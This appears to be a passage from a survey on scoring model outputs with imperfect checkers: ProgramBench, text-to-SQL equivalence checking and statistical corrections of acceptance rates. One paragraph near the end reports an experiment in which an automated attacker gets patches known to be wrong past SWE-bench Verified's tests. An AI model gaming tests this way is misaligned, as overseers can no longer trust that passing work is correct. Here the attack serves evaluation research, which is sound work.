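*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by defining correct behaviour as whatever an existing program does. The model is given a working program, which it can run but not read, and its documentation. It has to write new source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

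An AI agent wrote the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording the results. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. The tests check only what a user could observe, such as printed text or the files a program creates. Yang and colleagues discarded tests that the original program did not pass reliably and tests that a dummy program passed. They also had the agent revise weak tests, such as those that check only whether the program finishes without an error.

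A larger test suite is more likely to reject a correct program. If each of 770 tests had an independent 0.1% chance of rejecting a correct program, it would pass all of them only 46% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for tests that require behavior that a correct program need not have. They found none that used commands missing from the documentation. In five tasks the output could have depended on details such as rounding, but no test checked those details. A model can also run the original program to see how it behaves in any case a test might cover, which is impossible when the tests come from a developer's private choices.

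The generated test suites also run about as much of the original code as the developers' own tests do. Both cover 82% of the lines in the data tool jq. For the PHP interpreter, the generated tests cover 62% and the developers' tests cover 65%. Coverage doesn't measure whether the tests would detect a fault in the code they run.

When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test on any task, and the best model passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. They warn that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of a program works, since one failed test can reveal a basic flaw. Repeated tests of the same feature can also distort that share. Vetto, a company that makes evaluation tasks, built a 50-task benchmark on the same idea, *ProgramBench Vetted*, which adds controls for duplicate tests.

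## Scoring database queries

Evaluators can score a database query by comparing its text with a reference query, by running it, or by using a solver to search for data on which the two queries return different results. These methods often score the same query differently. In text-to-SQL, a model receives a question in ordinary language and a description of a database, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from tables. A query specifies which columns to return, which tables they come from and which conditions the rows must meet. SQL has several ways to express most conditions, so many queries can answer the same question.

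### Three queries for one question

Suppose a table called `staff` holds each employee's name and salary. No cell is empty and no name appears twice.

| name | salary |
|---|---|
| Ana | 52,000 |
| Ben | 48,000 |
| Chloe | 61,000 |

The task is to list everyone who earns the highest salary.

- **Reference:** `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM staff)` finds the highest salary and returns everyone who earns it.
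- **Correct rewrite:** `SELECT name FROM staff AS a WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM staff AS b WHERE b.salary > a.salary)` returns everyone whom nobody out-earns.
- **Wrong query:** `SELECT name FROM staff ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1` sorts the table by salary, highest first, and returns one row. If two people tie for the highest salary, it leaves one out.

All three return Chloe on this table.

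| | Exact match | Execution accuracy | Bounded check, 1 row | Bounded check, 2 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Accept | Accept | No counterexample | No counterexample |
| Correct rewrite | Reject | Accept | No counterexample | No counterexample |
| Wrong query | Reject | Accept | No counterexample | Counterexample |

Some evaluators compare queries part by part instead of as whole strings, but they also reject the correct rewrite because its condition differs from the reference's. Execution accuracy is the share of a model's queries that return the same result as the reference on a test database. The wrong query counts as correct under this metric because the test data contain no tie.

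Bounded equivalence checking looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. The bound is the largest number of rows allowed in each table. The checker treats every cell as an unknown, writes each query's result as a formula in those unknowns, and uses an SMT solver to search for values that make the results differ. Any such values form a counterexample. The wrong query always agrees with the reference when the table has one row, but with two rows the solver can find a counterexample where Ana and Ben have the same salary, so the reference returns two names and the wrong query returns one.

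### Execution accuracy errs in both directions

Even a query with an obvious mistake can return the correct result by accident. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query that omits a condition such as "salary above 50,000", which still passes if every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. When a test database has little data, many unrelated queries agree because they return nothing.

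Execution accuracy can also reject correct queries. If a question asks for names and salaries, a query that returns the salary first gives the same information, but a cell-by-cell comparison rejects it. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) reports stricter and looser versions of execution accuracy, and the gaps between them show how many rejections come from column order or harmless extra information. The paper treats its strictest version as a lower bound on true accuracy, which is valid only if that version rejects more correct queries than it accepts incorrect ones.

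Row order can cause a checker to reject a correct query or accept a wrong one. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, compares results as sets, ignoring row order and repeated rows. It therefore doesn't reject a query over row order when the question didn't specify one, but it also accepts a list in the wrong order when the question asked for a ranking. *UniQL* (2026) describes a stricter comparison that counts repeated rows and checks the order when the query calls for one. An even stricter rule would check the order if either the reference query or the generated one sorts its rows, but this would reject a correct query that sorts its output without being asked.

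One solution is to choose the comparison for each question. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) compares results as sets by default and as ordered lists when the question asks for an order. For a request such as "any two papers" by an author, it accepts any two rows from the full list of that author's papers.

### SpotIt

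In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) measured how often execution accuracy accepts a query that is not equivalent to the reference. They took the queries that ten leading systems wrote for the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set, computed each system's execution accuracy, and ran a bounded checker on every query that passed.

SpotIt's checker extends VeriEQL, a bounded equivalence checker from 2024, to handle dates and text more precisely. For example, it represents a date as a year, a month and a day, with rules for leap years, so it can analyze queries that filter by year. It searches for counterexamples with one row per table, then two, and so on up to five, with a limit of 600 seconds for each pair of queries. When the solver finds a counterexample, SpotIt runs both queries on it in SQLite, a real database program, and counts it only if the results differ. Between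 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed this test.

The scores of all ten systems fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The table shows the four highest-scoring systems and the lowest, with their ranks in brackets.

| System | Execution accuracy | After SpotIt | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.3% (1) | 58.8% (3) | 12.5 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 59.8% (1) | 10.7 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 55.9% (6) | 13.5 |
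| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 59.5% (2) | 9.8 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4% (10) | 51.4% (10) | 12.1 |

Klopfenstein and colleagues also ran each system's queries on the counterexamples found for the other systems, which lowered the scores by up to one more point. The paper's introduction gives the drops as 11.3% to 14.2%, which does not match the paper's figures for the ten systems.

A counterexample proves that two queries differ but doesn't show which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 counterexamples for CSC-SQL. The model's query was wrong in 26% of them, and the question was ambiguous in another 10%. In more than half, the main problem was the reference query. If the sample is representative, only about 3 of the 12.5 points that CSC-SQL lost came from its own mistakes.

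One faulty reference was meant to find patients with an abnormal result on a blood test, which the database records as anything other than "-" or "+-". The annotator wrote `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the condition excludes only "-". On BIRD's test database, the faulty reference and the model's correct query still returned the same date of birth. Another question, which asked how many male patients met several conditions, was ambiguous. The reference counted a patient once for each examination, while the model's query counted each patient once.

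Agreement among systems was a good sign of a faulty reference. For 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed on the test database but that SpotIt showed to differ from the reference. The reference was wrong in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the models were wrong in only 2.

### Unrealistic counterexamples

Some counterexamples could never occur in practice. One of BIRD's questions is about a football team's average speed of build-up play. The model's query skips missing speeds, while the reference query leaves them out of the sum but still counts their rows. The two queries give different answers only if a speed is missing, and none is missing in the real data.

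*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore added constraints drawn from the test databases, such as "this column is never empty" or "this column has one of four values". A program proposed 6,264 constraints, and a language model removed those that seemed to hold only by chance, leaving 1,916. Scores fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points with these constraints, compared with 8.7 to 12.5 in the same paper without them.

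Constraints can also hide real errors. One question asks for districts where the average income exceeds 8,000, but the reference query also accepts an average of exactly 8,000. Incomes in the test database start at 8,110, so a constraint copied from the data would rule out the only value that exposes the mistake. Here the language model relaxed the constraint, and the checker found the counterexample.

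### What "no counterexample" shows

If a checker finishes its search without finding a counterexample, the two queries agree on every database within the bound that satisfies the constraints, assuming the checker models SQL correctly. They may still differ on larger databases. A query that returns the top five rows of a table and one that returns the top ten differ only when the table has at least six rows, so SpotIt, with its limit of five, could not tell them apart. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) describes two queries that differ only in whether a group needs "more than 3" or "at least 3" rows, so a checker needs a group of exactly three rows to tell them apart.

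Klopfenstein and colleagues tried bounds from 1 to 7 rows and found few new counterexamples beyond 3. This suggests that differences first appearing at four to seven rows are rare in BIRD, but these searches could not detect differences that need fifty rows.

No program can decide in every case whether two SQL queries are equivalent on databases of all sizes, but some tools can prove it for particular pairs. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a tool that attempts the proof in Lean and ignores column names, so queries with the same rows but different labels count as equivalent. Such tools can leave many pairs undecided. In *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026), a test of 180 queries paired with rewritten versions, SQLSolver proved 14 pairs equivalent and settled none of the others. VeriEQL, with a bound of one row, found 51 pairs equivalent and returned errors on the other 129 because it could not process the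 SQL they used.

A score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts pairs it cannot check. SpotIt treats a pair that it cannot process, or that runs out of time, as if it had found no counterexample. This matters little on BIRD, where SpotIt could process 94% to 97% of the pairs. On 135 harder questions from Spider 2.0, another benchmark, GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% on the test database to 36.3% under SpotIt. GPT-5 had passed the test database on 57 questions, but SpotIt could process only 29 of those pairs, and it found counterexamples for 8. The final score therefore counts 49 queries as correct, 28 of which had no equivalence check. The 36.3% is an upper bound on the share of queries equivalent to the reference, and probably a loose one.

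Checkers also make mistakes on queries they can process. An and Rigger ran several checkers on 26,665 pairs of queries and reran every counterexample in a real database. For the solver-based checkers, the share of pairs with a false counterexample ranged from 0.61% to 24.43%, depending on the tool and the benchmark. Most of these false counterexamples came from queries that sort rows and keep only the first. When several rows tie for first place, the database may choose a different one from the checker's model. VeriEQL also missed some obvious differences, such as treating the condition "name is a" as equivalent to "name is a, or name2 is b".

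An and Rigger's tool fills small tables with random values, including constants from the two queries and values adjacent to those constants, and runs both queries in a real database. It cannot prove that two queries are equivalent, but all its counterexamples are real. On Spider and BIRD it found more than 90% of the counterexamples that the two strongest competing tools found, and many that they missed. It takes 0.12 seconds per pair on average, so evaluators can run it first and send a solver only the pairs for which it finds no counterexample.

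### A two-row bound during training

Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL to improve the reward for training a text-to-SQL model. Training usually rewards a query if it returns the same result as the reference query on one database, so a wrong query can earn the reward by chance. Zhu and Choi ran VeriEQL on the queries that had earned this reward, with a bound of two rows per table and a limit of 30 seconds. An and Rigger also chose a bound of two rows for their comparison. VeriEQL found 45% fewer counterexamples on Spider with one row than with two. On BIRD, it took 13.6 times as long with three rows as with two and found few more.

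If VeriEQL found a counterexample, the reward fell from 1 to 0.8. If it found the queries equivalent within the bound, ran out of time or could not process them, the reward stayed at 1. Zhu and Choi kept the penalty small because the checker can be wrong. Giving inconclusive cases full reward avoids penalizing correct queries that use features VeriEQL does not support, but wrong queries with those features also go unpenalized.

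Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of the queries that had earned the reward, and the share did not fall as the model improved. SpotIt's figures work out to a refuted share of 14% to 19% among queries that passed the test database. The two rates are hard to compare because Zhu and Choi's queries came from a model in training and answered different questions, and some of VeriEQL's counterexamples may have been false.

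### Audits of the references

Most text-to-SQL papers still report execution accuracy against one reference query per question. *PV-SQL* (2026), for example, reports it on the development sets of Spider (1,034 questions) and BIRD (1,534), and on Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset of BIRD. For the two BIRD sets, it adds a score that also reflects how fast a query runs.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent flag suspicious questions and SQL experts make the final decisions. Zhu and Choi, from the same group, had experts check every question in a sample of BIRD's training set.

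| Questions | Number audited | With any error | Reference query corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| BIRD development set, random sample | 100 | 48% | 41% |
| BIRD training set, random sample | about 2,500 | 61.1% | 52.1% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 62.8% | not reported |

"Any error" includes ambiguous questions and mistakes in the background notes BIRD supplies with each question, so it overstates how many reference queries are wrong. Some of the reported errors also depend on how strictly one reads a question, such as whether a patient's age can be the current year minus the year of birth. Others are plain mistakes. For a question about tweets with over 1,000 likes, the reference query selected those with more than 10, and a Spider 2.0 reference query swapped latitude and longitude.

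An AI reviewer cannot replace the experts because it found only 24.5% of the errors in the training set, though 90.6% of the errors it reported were real.

Jin and Zhu corrected the random sample of 100 questions and reran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first, while four systems scored lower. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.32. With 100 questions, each answer is worth one percentage point, so some of the changes in rank are probably due to chance.

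Faulty references also make a stricter checker less useful. A correct query can differ from a wrong reference and still return the same rows on the test database. Execution accuracy accepts such a query, but an equivalence checker rejects it, as happened in many of SpotIt's cases. Evaluators should therefore correct the references before switching to a stricter comparison.

Even with a correct reference, a reasonable query can be marked wrong if the question has several reasonable readings. After training on corrected data, Zhu and Choi's best model scored 93.8% on a corrected version of Mini-Dev, about the same as the 92.96% reported for people on a different set of BIRD questions. They examined 64 remaining failures on this version and on a second one with only the reference queries corrected. In 44 of the 64 (69%), the model's query followed a defensible reading that differed from the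 reference's. One question asked about "Fresno schools", and Fresno is both a city and a county. An evaluator who keeps such a question could store one reference for each reading and accept a query equivalent to any of them.

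## Estimating the true correct rate from a checker's verdicts

A checker's acceptance rate A differs from the correct rate p by an amount that depends on the checker's errors. Without labelled outputs, an evaluator can report only a range for p. With a few hundred labels, they can correct A and calculate how uncertain the result is, provided the labels come from a suitable sample of outputs.

### Bounds without labels

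An acceptance rate alone does not limit p. A 52% acceptance rate could come from a model that is always wrong, if the checker accepts 52% of wrong outputs, or from a model that is always right, if the checker accepts 52% of correct outputs. Bounding p requires at least one assumption about the checker. Earlier sections assumed that every accepted output is correct, which gives a lower bound, and that every refuted output is wrong, which gives an upper bound.

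These bounds also have sampling error. If a sound checker accepts 520 of 1,000 outputs, the 52% acceptance rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true correct rate is above about 49%.

### Correcting the score with measured error rates

If the evaluator knows s and f, they can solve the equation A = sp + f(1 − p) for p:

p = (A − f) / (s − f)

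Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive. In the example of 100 outputs, A is 0.52, s is 0.833 and f is 0.05, so p = 0.47 / 0.783 = 0.60, which is the rate the experts found.

In practice the evaluator estimates s from outputs that people have labelled correct, and f from outputs they have labelled wrong. Suppose the checker scores n outputs, and the labelled set has m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs, separate from the n. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the standard error, SE, as

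SE² = [ A(1 − A)/n + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)²

With 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labelled outputs of each kind, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00025, 0.00025 and 0.00004. Dividing their sum by 0.783² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 66%. The raw score has a standard error of only 1.6 points, but its interval, 49% to 55%, excludes the true rate of 60%.

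Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. Even with a million scored outputs, the standard error would be 2.2 points because of the uncertainty in s and f.

Dividing by s − f amplifies errors most when the checker is poor. If s is 60% and f is 40%, every error in A is multiplied by five, so a standard error of 1.6 points in the raw score becomes about 8 points, before adding any uncertainty in s and f. The corrected estimate can then be further from the truth than the raw score.

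The formula also gives a range for p when the evaluator knows the error rates only roughly. As long as A lies between f and s, the estimate falls as s or f rises. If s is between 75% and 100% and f is between 0% and 10%, a score of 52% puts p between (0.52 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 47% and 0.52/0.75 = 69%.

The plain formula is unreliable when a labelled set is small. If a checker accepts none of 20 wrong outputs, the estimate of f is zero, and the formula treats that estimate as exact. *How to Correctly Report* recommends adding one accepted and one rejected output to each labelled group, which turns 0 of 20 into 1 of 22, or 4.5%. In its simulations, with s at 90%, f at 30%, 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labels, the adjusted 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the few values of p where the raw score is correct.

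### Auditing by verdict

Another method is to label a random sample of the accepted outputs and a random sample of the rejected ones. If v₁ is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and v₀ is the share of rejected outputs that are correct, then

p = A v₁ + (1 − A) v₀

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) published an audit of this kind in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They made false conjectures by dropping one assumption from known theorems, then trained models to find counterexamples. For each conjecture, a short program written by a language model checked that a proposed counterexample satisfied the remaining assumptions and violated the conclusion. These programs used shortcuts that are not valid in every case, so judging the code would have been slow and subjective. One author instead judged 177 of the programs' verdicts.

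| | Valid counterexample | Not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Rejected | 2 | 74 | 76 |

Suppose the checker accepts 40% of a model's outputs. Then p = 0.4 × 99/101 + 0.6 × 2/76 = 39.2% + 1.6% = 40.8%. Because the samples are small, the 95% interval for v₁ (99/101) runs from about 93% to nearly 100%, and the one for v₀ (2/76) from about 0.3% to 9%. The estimate of p would be 37% if both shares were at the low end of their intervals and 45% if both were at the high end. Zouak and colleagues note that a single person did the labelling and that 177 decisions give only a rough bound on the error rate.

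They call the 2 of 101 a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but in the terms used here it is 100% minus precision. At 40% acceptance, wrong accepted outputs are 0.8% of all outputs and wrong outputs are 59.2%, so f would be about 1.3%.

The audit can also cover inconclusive verdicts. In the earlier timeout example, a checker accepted 50% of the outputs, rejected 30% and ran out of time on 20%, which put p between 50% and 70% if its verdicts were right. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs, and an expert labels 100 from each group and finds that 98 of the accepted, 3 of the rejected and 45 of the timed-out outputs are correct. The estimate is 0.5 × 98% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 45% = 58.9%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The labels on timed-out outputs narrow the range the most.

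As in tests of model judges, people who label outputs should not see the checker's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls the labels towards agreement. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having people judge 200 cases blind, after the checker was finished and frozen. The people agreed with the checker on 98.0% of the cases. The checker should be frozen before the audit because a developer who keeps adjusting it to fit the audited cases will make it look better than it is on new ones.

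### Prediction-powered inference

If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the model's own outputs, the evaluator doesn't need s and f. The evaluator can measure the difference between the checker's score and the true correct rate on the labelled outputs, then correct the checker's score on the other outputs by that difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. In the running example, the checker accepts 52% of the labelled outputs and experts find 60% of them correct, so the checker's score is 8 points too low. If it also accepts 52% of the other outputs, the estimate is 52% + 8 points = 60%.

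A variant called PPI++ starts from the share of labelled outputs that are correct and adjusts it. If the checker accepts a larger share of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, so the method raises the estimate by a fraction λ of the difference. The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the standard error. If the checker is useless, the best λ is zero and the method uses only the labels.

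The table compares the methods when experts label 400 randomly chosen outputs and the checker alone scores 1,000 others. The standard errors come from applying the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* to the running example's p, s and f.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw checker score | 52% | 1.6 points |
| Labels alone | 60% | 2.4 points |
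| Rogan-Gladen | 60% | 2.9 points |
| PPI | 60% | 2.3 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | 1.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise here than ignoring the checker and counting the correct outputs among the 400. It would become more precise, at about 2.0 points, if the checker scored many more outputs, but only with a good checker. When s equals 1 − f and half the outputs are correct, both must exceed about 85%, however many outputs the checker scores. *How to Correctly Report* tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. All seven fell short, so labelling the model's outputs directly would have been more precise. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

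PPI++ has a standard error of 1.9 points, which is lower than the 400 labels alone would give and matches what an expert would get by labelling about 690 outputs. An audit by verdict has the same standard error if it uses the same 400 labels and takes the acceptance rate from all 1,400 outputs. *Efficient Inference* proves that the two approaches are equivalent in large samples when the checker's verdict is yes or no. Using the verdicts to choose which outputs to label can reduce the error a little more. In this example, the best split is nearly two rejected outputs for every accepted one, because 21% of the rejected outputs are correct and only 4% of the accepted ones are wrong.

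PPI needs labels from the same model on the same mix of prompts, whereas Rogan-Gladen can reuse old labels if s and f have not changed. Suppose the labels come from an older model that is right 40% of the time. The checker accepts 36.3% of its outputs, which is 3.7 points too low. The checker's rate for the new model is 8 points too low, so PPI corrects by too little and gives 55.7%. Rogan-Gladen still gives the correct 60%. *How to Correctly Report* favours Rogan-Gladen because it can reuse old labels, but evidence that s and f often change between models weakens this argument.

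### Error rates measured on the wrong outputs

In Rabe and colleagues' results on missing assumptions, the DeepHOL prover proved 26.20% of the network's guesses as new theorems, and another 5.99% were already known. DeepHOL could prove about 58% of known theorems. If it proved true new guesses at the same rate, dividing 26.20% by 0.58 would give 45.2%, and adding the 5.99% would mean that about 51% of the guesses were true. That rate may not hold for the network's guesses.

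But the 58% comes from theorems that people wrote, and the network's statements may be easier or harder to prove. If DeepHOL could prove 80% of the true guesses, the share of true guesses would be 39%, and if it could prove 40% of them, the share would be 71%. Rabe and colleagues reported only the lower bound of 32.19%, which doesn't depend on the 58%.

An evaluator could get a better estimate by having experts check a random sample of the unproved guesses. If they found that 10 of 50 were true, the estimate would be 32.2% + 0.2 × 67.8% = 45.8%. A stronger prover could settle some of the sample, but a person would still have to check the rest.

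The recall must also come from the same checker settings as the score. The SMT solver that Alfarano and colleagues used had a recall of 82.6% with a ten-minute limit and 94.1% with a one-hour limit. A score of 50% measured with the ten-minute limit therefore corrects to 60.5%, while using the one-hour recall would wrongly give 53.1%. They measured both recalls on functions built to be correct, so the figures may not hold for functions that a network proposes.

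### Error rates that differ between models

If the evaluator uses estimates s′ and f′ when the true rates are s and f, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is off by

[ (s − s′) p + (f − f′)(1 − p) ] / (s′ − f′)

Suppose model X is right 60% of the time and model Y 66%, but Y writes longer answers, and the checker accepts 83.3% of X's correct outputs and only 70% of Y's. If the checker also accepts 5% of each model's incorrect outputs (f = 5%), the raw scores are 52.0% for X and 47.9% for Y. An evaluator who measures s on X and uses it to correct both scores gets 60% for X and 55% for Y. The raw scores already put the models in the wrong order, and the correction widens the gap.

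Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on real data by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. This benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler could check each method against the true difference. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The table shows each method's result with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, points | 95% interval |
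|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The corrected score with shared labels was wrong despite its narrow interval. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09) and did better on Qwen's (0.38), so no single pair of error rates could fit both models. Using separate labels for each model removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

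Fiedler recommends measuring s − f for each model before correcting anything, and distrusting shared labels when the two values differ. This check can miss smaller problems. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and the intervals for the difference in s − f included zero. Yet Rogan-Gladen with shared labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 points behind with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded the true difference. Model-specific PPI++ gave differences between −0.4 and −0.9 points, and seems the best default when an evaluator can get labels for each model.

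### Labels from one side of the verdict

Labeling only the accepted outputs, which are the ones people want to use, gives the checker's precision. Multiplying precision by A gives the share of all outputs that are both correct and accepted, which is a lower bound on p. In the running example, this is 0.52 × 96.2% = 50%. The true value depends on how many of the 48 rejected outputs were correct, which these labels don't show. If none were, p would be 50%; if 10 were, 60%; and if 30 were, 80%.

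Auditing only the failures misses wrong outputs that the checker accepts. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that its model had often failed, so it could reveal tests that reject correct patches but gave little information about wrong patches that pass.

An evaluator who has labelled both accepted and rejected outputs can still put the counts into the wrong formula. In the counterexample audit, the checker accepted 99 of the 101 valid counterexamples (98.0%) and 2 of the 76 invalid ones (2.6%). These ratios depend on how many accepted and rejected outputs the auditor chose to label, so they don't estimate recall and f. Using them that way in Rogan-Gladen makes little difference at 40% acceptance, where it gives 39.2% and the audit formula gives 40.8%. At 10% acceptance, Rogan-Gladen gives 7.7% but the audit formula gives 12.2%, because valid counterexamples among the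 many rejected outputs then make up a fifth of all the valid ones.

### Corrections that return impossible numbers

When A is smaller than the estimate of f, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge decided whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the estimate of f used only three labelled items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

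*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that looked for defects in the conversations of AI agents handling transactions. The formula then estimates the share of defects, with "flagged" in place of "accepted". In one batch the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When A = 0, the estimate cannot be positive whatever the error rates, so only human review could show that the judge had missed defects.

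The same study measures the judge's recall and its score in different units. Recall was about 20%, and dividing a flagged rate of 10% by 0.2 suggests a true defect rate of 50%. But recall was measured over patterns of defect, while the score is measured over turns in a conversation, and a judge that misses a pattern may still catch some of the turns where it occurs. The paper therefore presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

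Some evaluators replace a negative estimate with zero. This is reasonable if the report also gives the interval, because 0% alone suggests that no outputs were correct, when there may be too few labels to tell.

### Several outputs per prompt

The standard errors above assume that outputs are independent, but a checker tends to make the same mistake on several answers to one prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier, using 24,998 mathematics prompts with eight answers each from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. (GRPO is a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt.) The formula for correlated judges applies here too. With k outputs per prompt and a correlation ρ, the sample is worth its actual number of outputs divided by

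1 + (k − 1) ρ

For k = 8 and ρ = 0.53 this is 4.71, so 800 labelled outputs from 100 prompts count as about 170 when estimating the checker's error rate. Labelling 800 outputs from more prompts is much more informative:

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 170 |
| 200 | 4 | 309 |
| 400 | 2 | 523 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 |

The correlation depends on the form of the answer. Xin found almost no correlation for answers with a unit written in words, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The overall correlation was 0.66 in a smaller test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The shared difficulty of a prompt may explain part of the correlation, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

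Verdicts on answers to the same prompt also tend to agree, which widens the interval around A. Three of the four checkers Xin tried gave all eight answers the same verdict on 65% of prompts. If each answer had an independent 26% chance of acceptance, the average rate, this would have happened on only 9% of them.

A simple way to allow for clustering is to resample whole prompts instead of single outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method, called a cluster bootstrap, on 65,704 pairs of review comments from 82 scientific papers, where a classifier decided whether the two comments in a pair were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. A computer then repeated these steps 10,000 times:

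1. Draw 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the raw rate from all their pairs.
2. Draw new values of s and f, spread around the measured ones as much as samples of 70 and 94 would allow.
3. Apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the three numbers.

The middle 95% of the 10,000 results is the confidence interval. For a model evaluation, prompts would take the place of papers.

### Repeated attempts

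Some scores count a prompt as solved if the checker accepts any of many attempts, as when Alfarano and colleagues gave their network 50 guesses per system. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong outputs, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent wrong attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the prompts and is always wrong on the others. Its score after 100 attempts would be about 67%, and at most 15% of the prompts counted as solved would really be solved.

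Correcting a score based on 100 attempts per problem is nearly impossible, because a tiny error in f, the checker's false accept rate, makes a large difference over that many attempts. To keep the chance of a wrong accept below 1%, f has to be about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that f is that low, the checker would have to reject about 30,000 independent wrong outputs in a row. A proof checked by Lean can meet this standard if the formal statement is right, but most test suites and model judges can't.

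Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that shows how far real errors can be from independent. An automated attacker tried to get patches known to be wrong past SWE-bench Verified's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 18.4% chance of success, two attempts would have been enough to exceed 28.5%. The attacker was deliberately looking for weak tests, so these rates don't apply to a model that is trying to solve the task.

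When many attempts are necessary, the evaluator can send every accepted output to a second, stricter checker or to an expert. The report should give the score for one attempt next to the score for many.

### Bounding the probability of a valid output

All the methods so far estimate p by sampling outputs. An evaluator who can run the model itself can instead add up the probabilities that the model gives to valid outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

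*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a checker. The program keeps a list of complete and partial responses and repeatedly takes the most probable one. If the response is partial, the program runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token. If the response is complete, the program runs the checker. The lower bound is the total probability of the accepted responses, and the upper bound is 100% minus the total probability of the rejected ones.

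Suppose the prompt asks for an even number below ten, and the model answers 4 with probability 50%, 8 with 20%, 7 with 15%, and something else with 15%. After the checker accepts 4, the bounds on the correct rate are 50% and 100%. Accepting 8 raises the lower bound to 70%, and rejecting 7 cuts the upper bound to 85%. The remaining 15-point gap comes from responses the program has not yet examined. Like inconclusive verdicts in a sample, these leave the correct rate uncertain, but more computing always shrinks their share.

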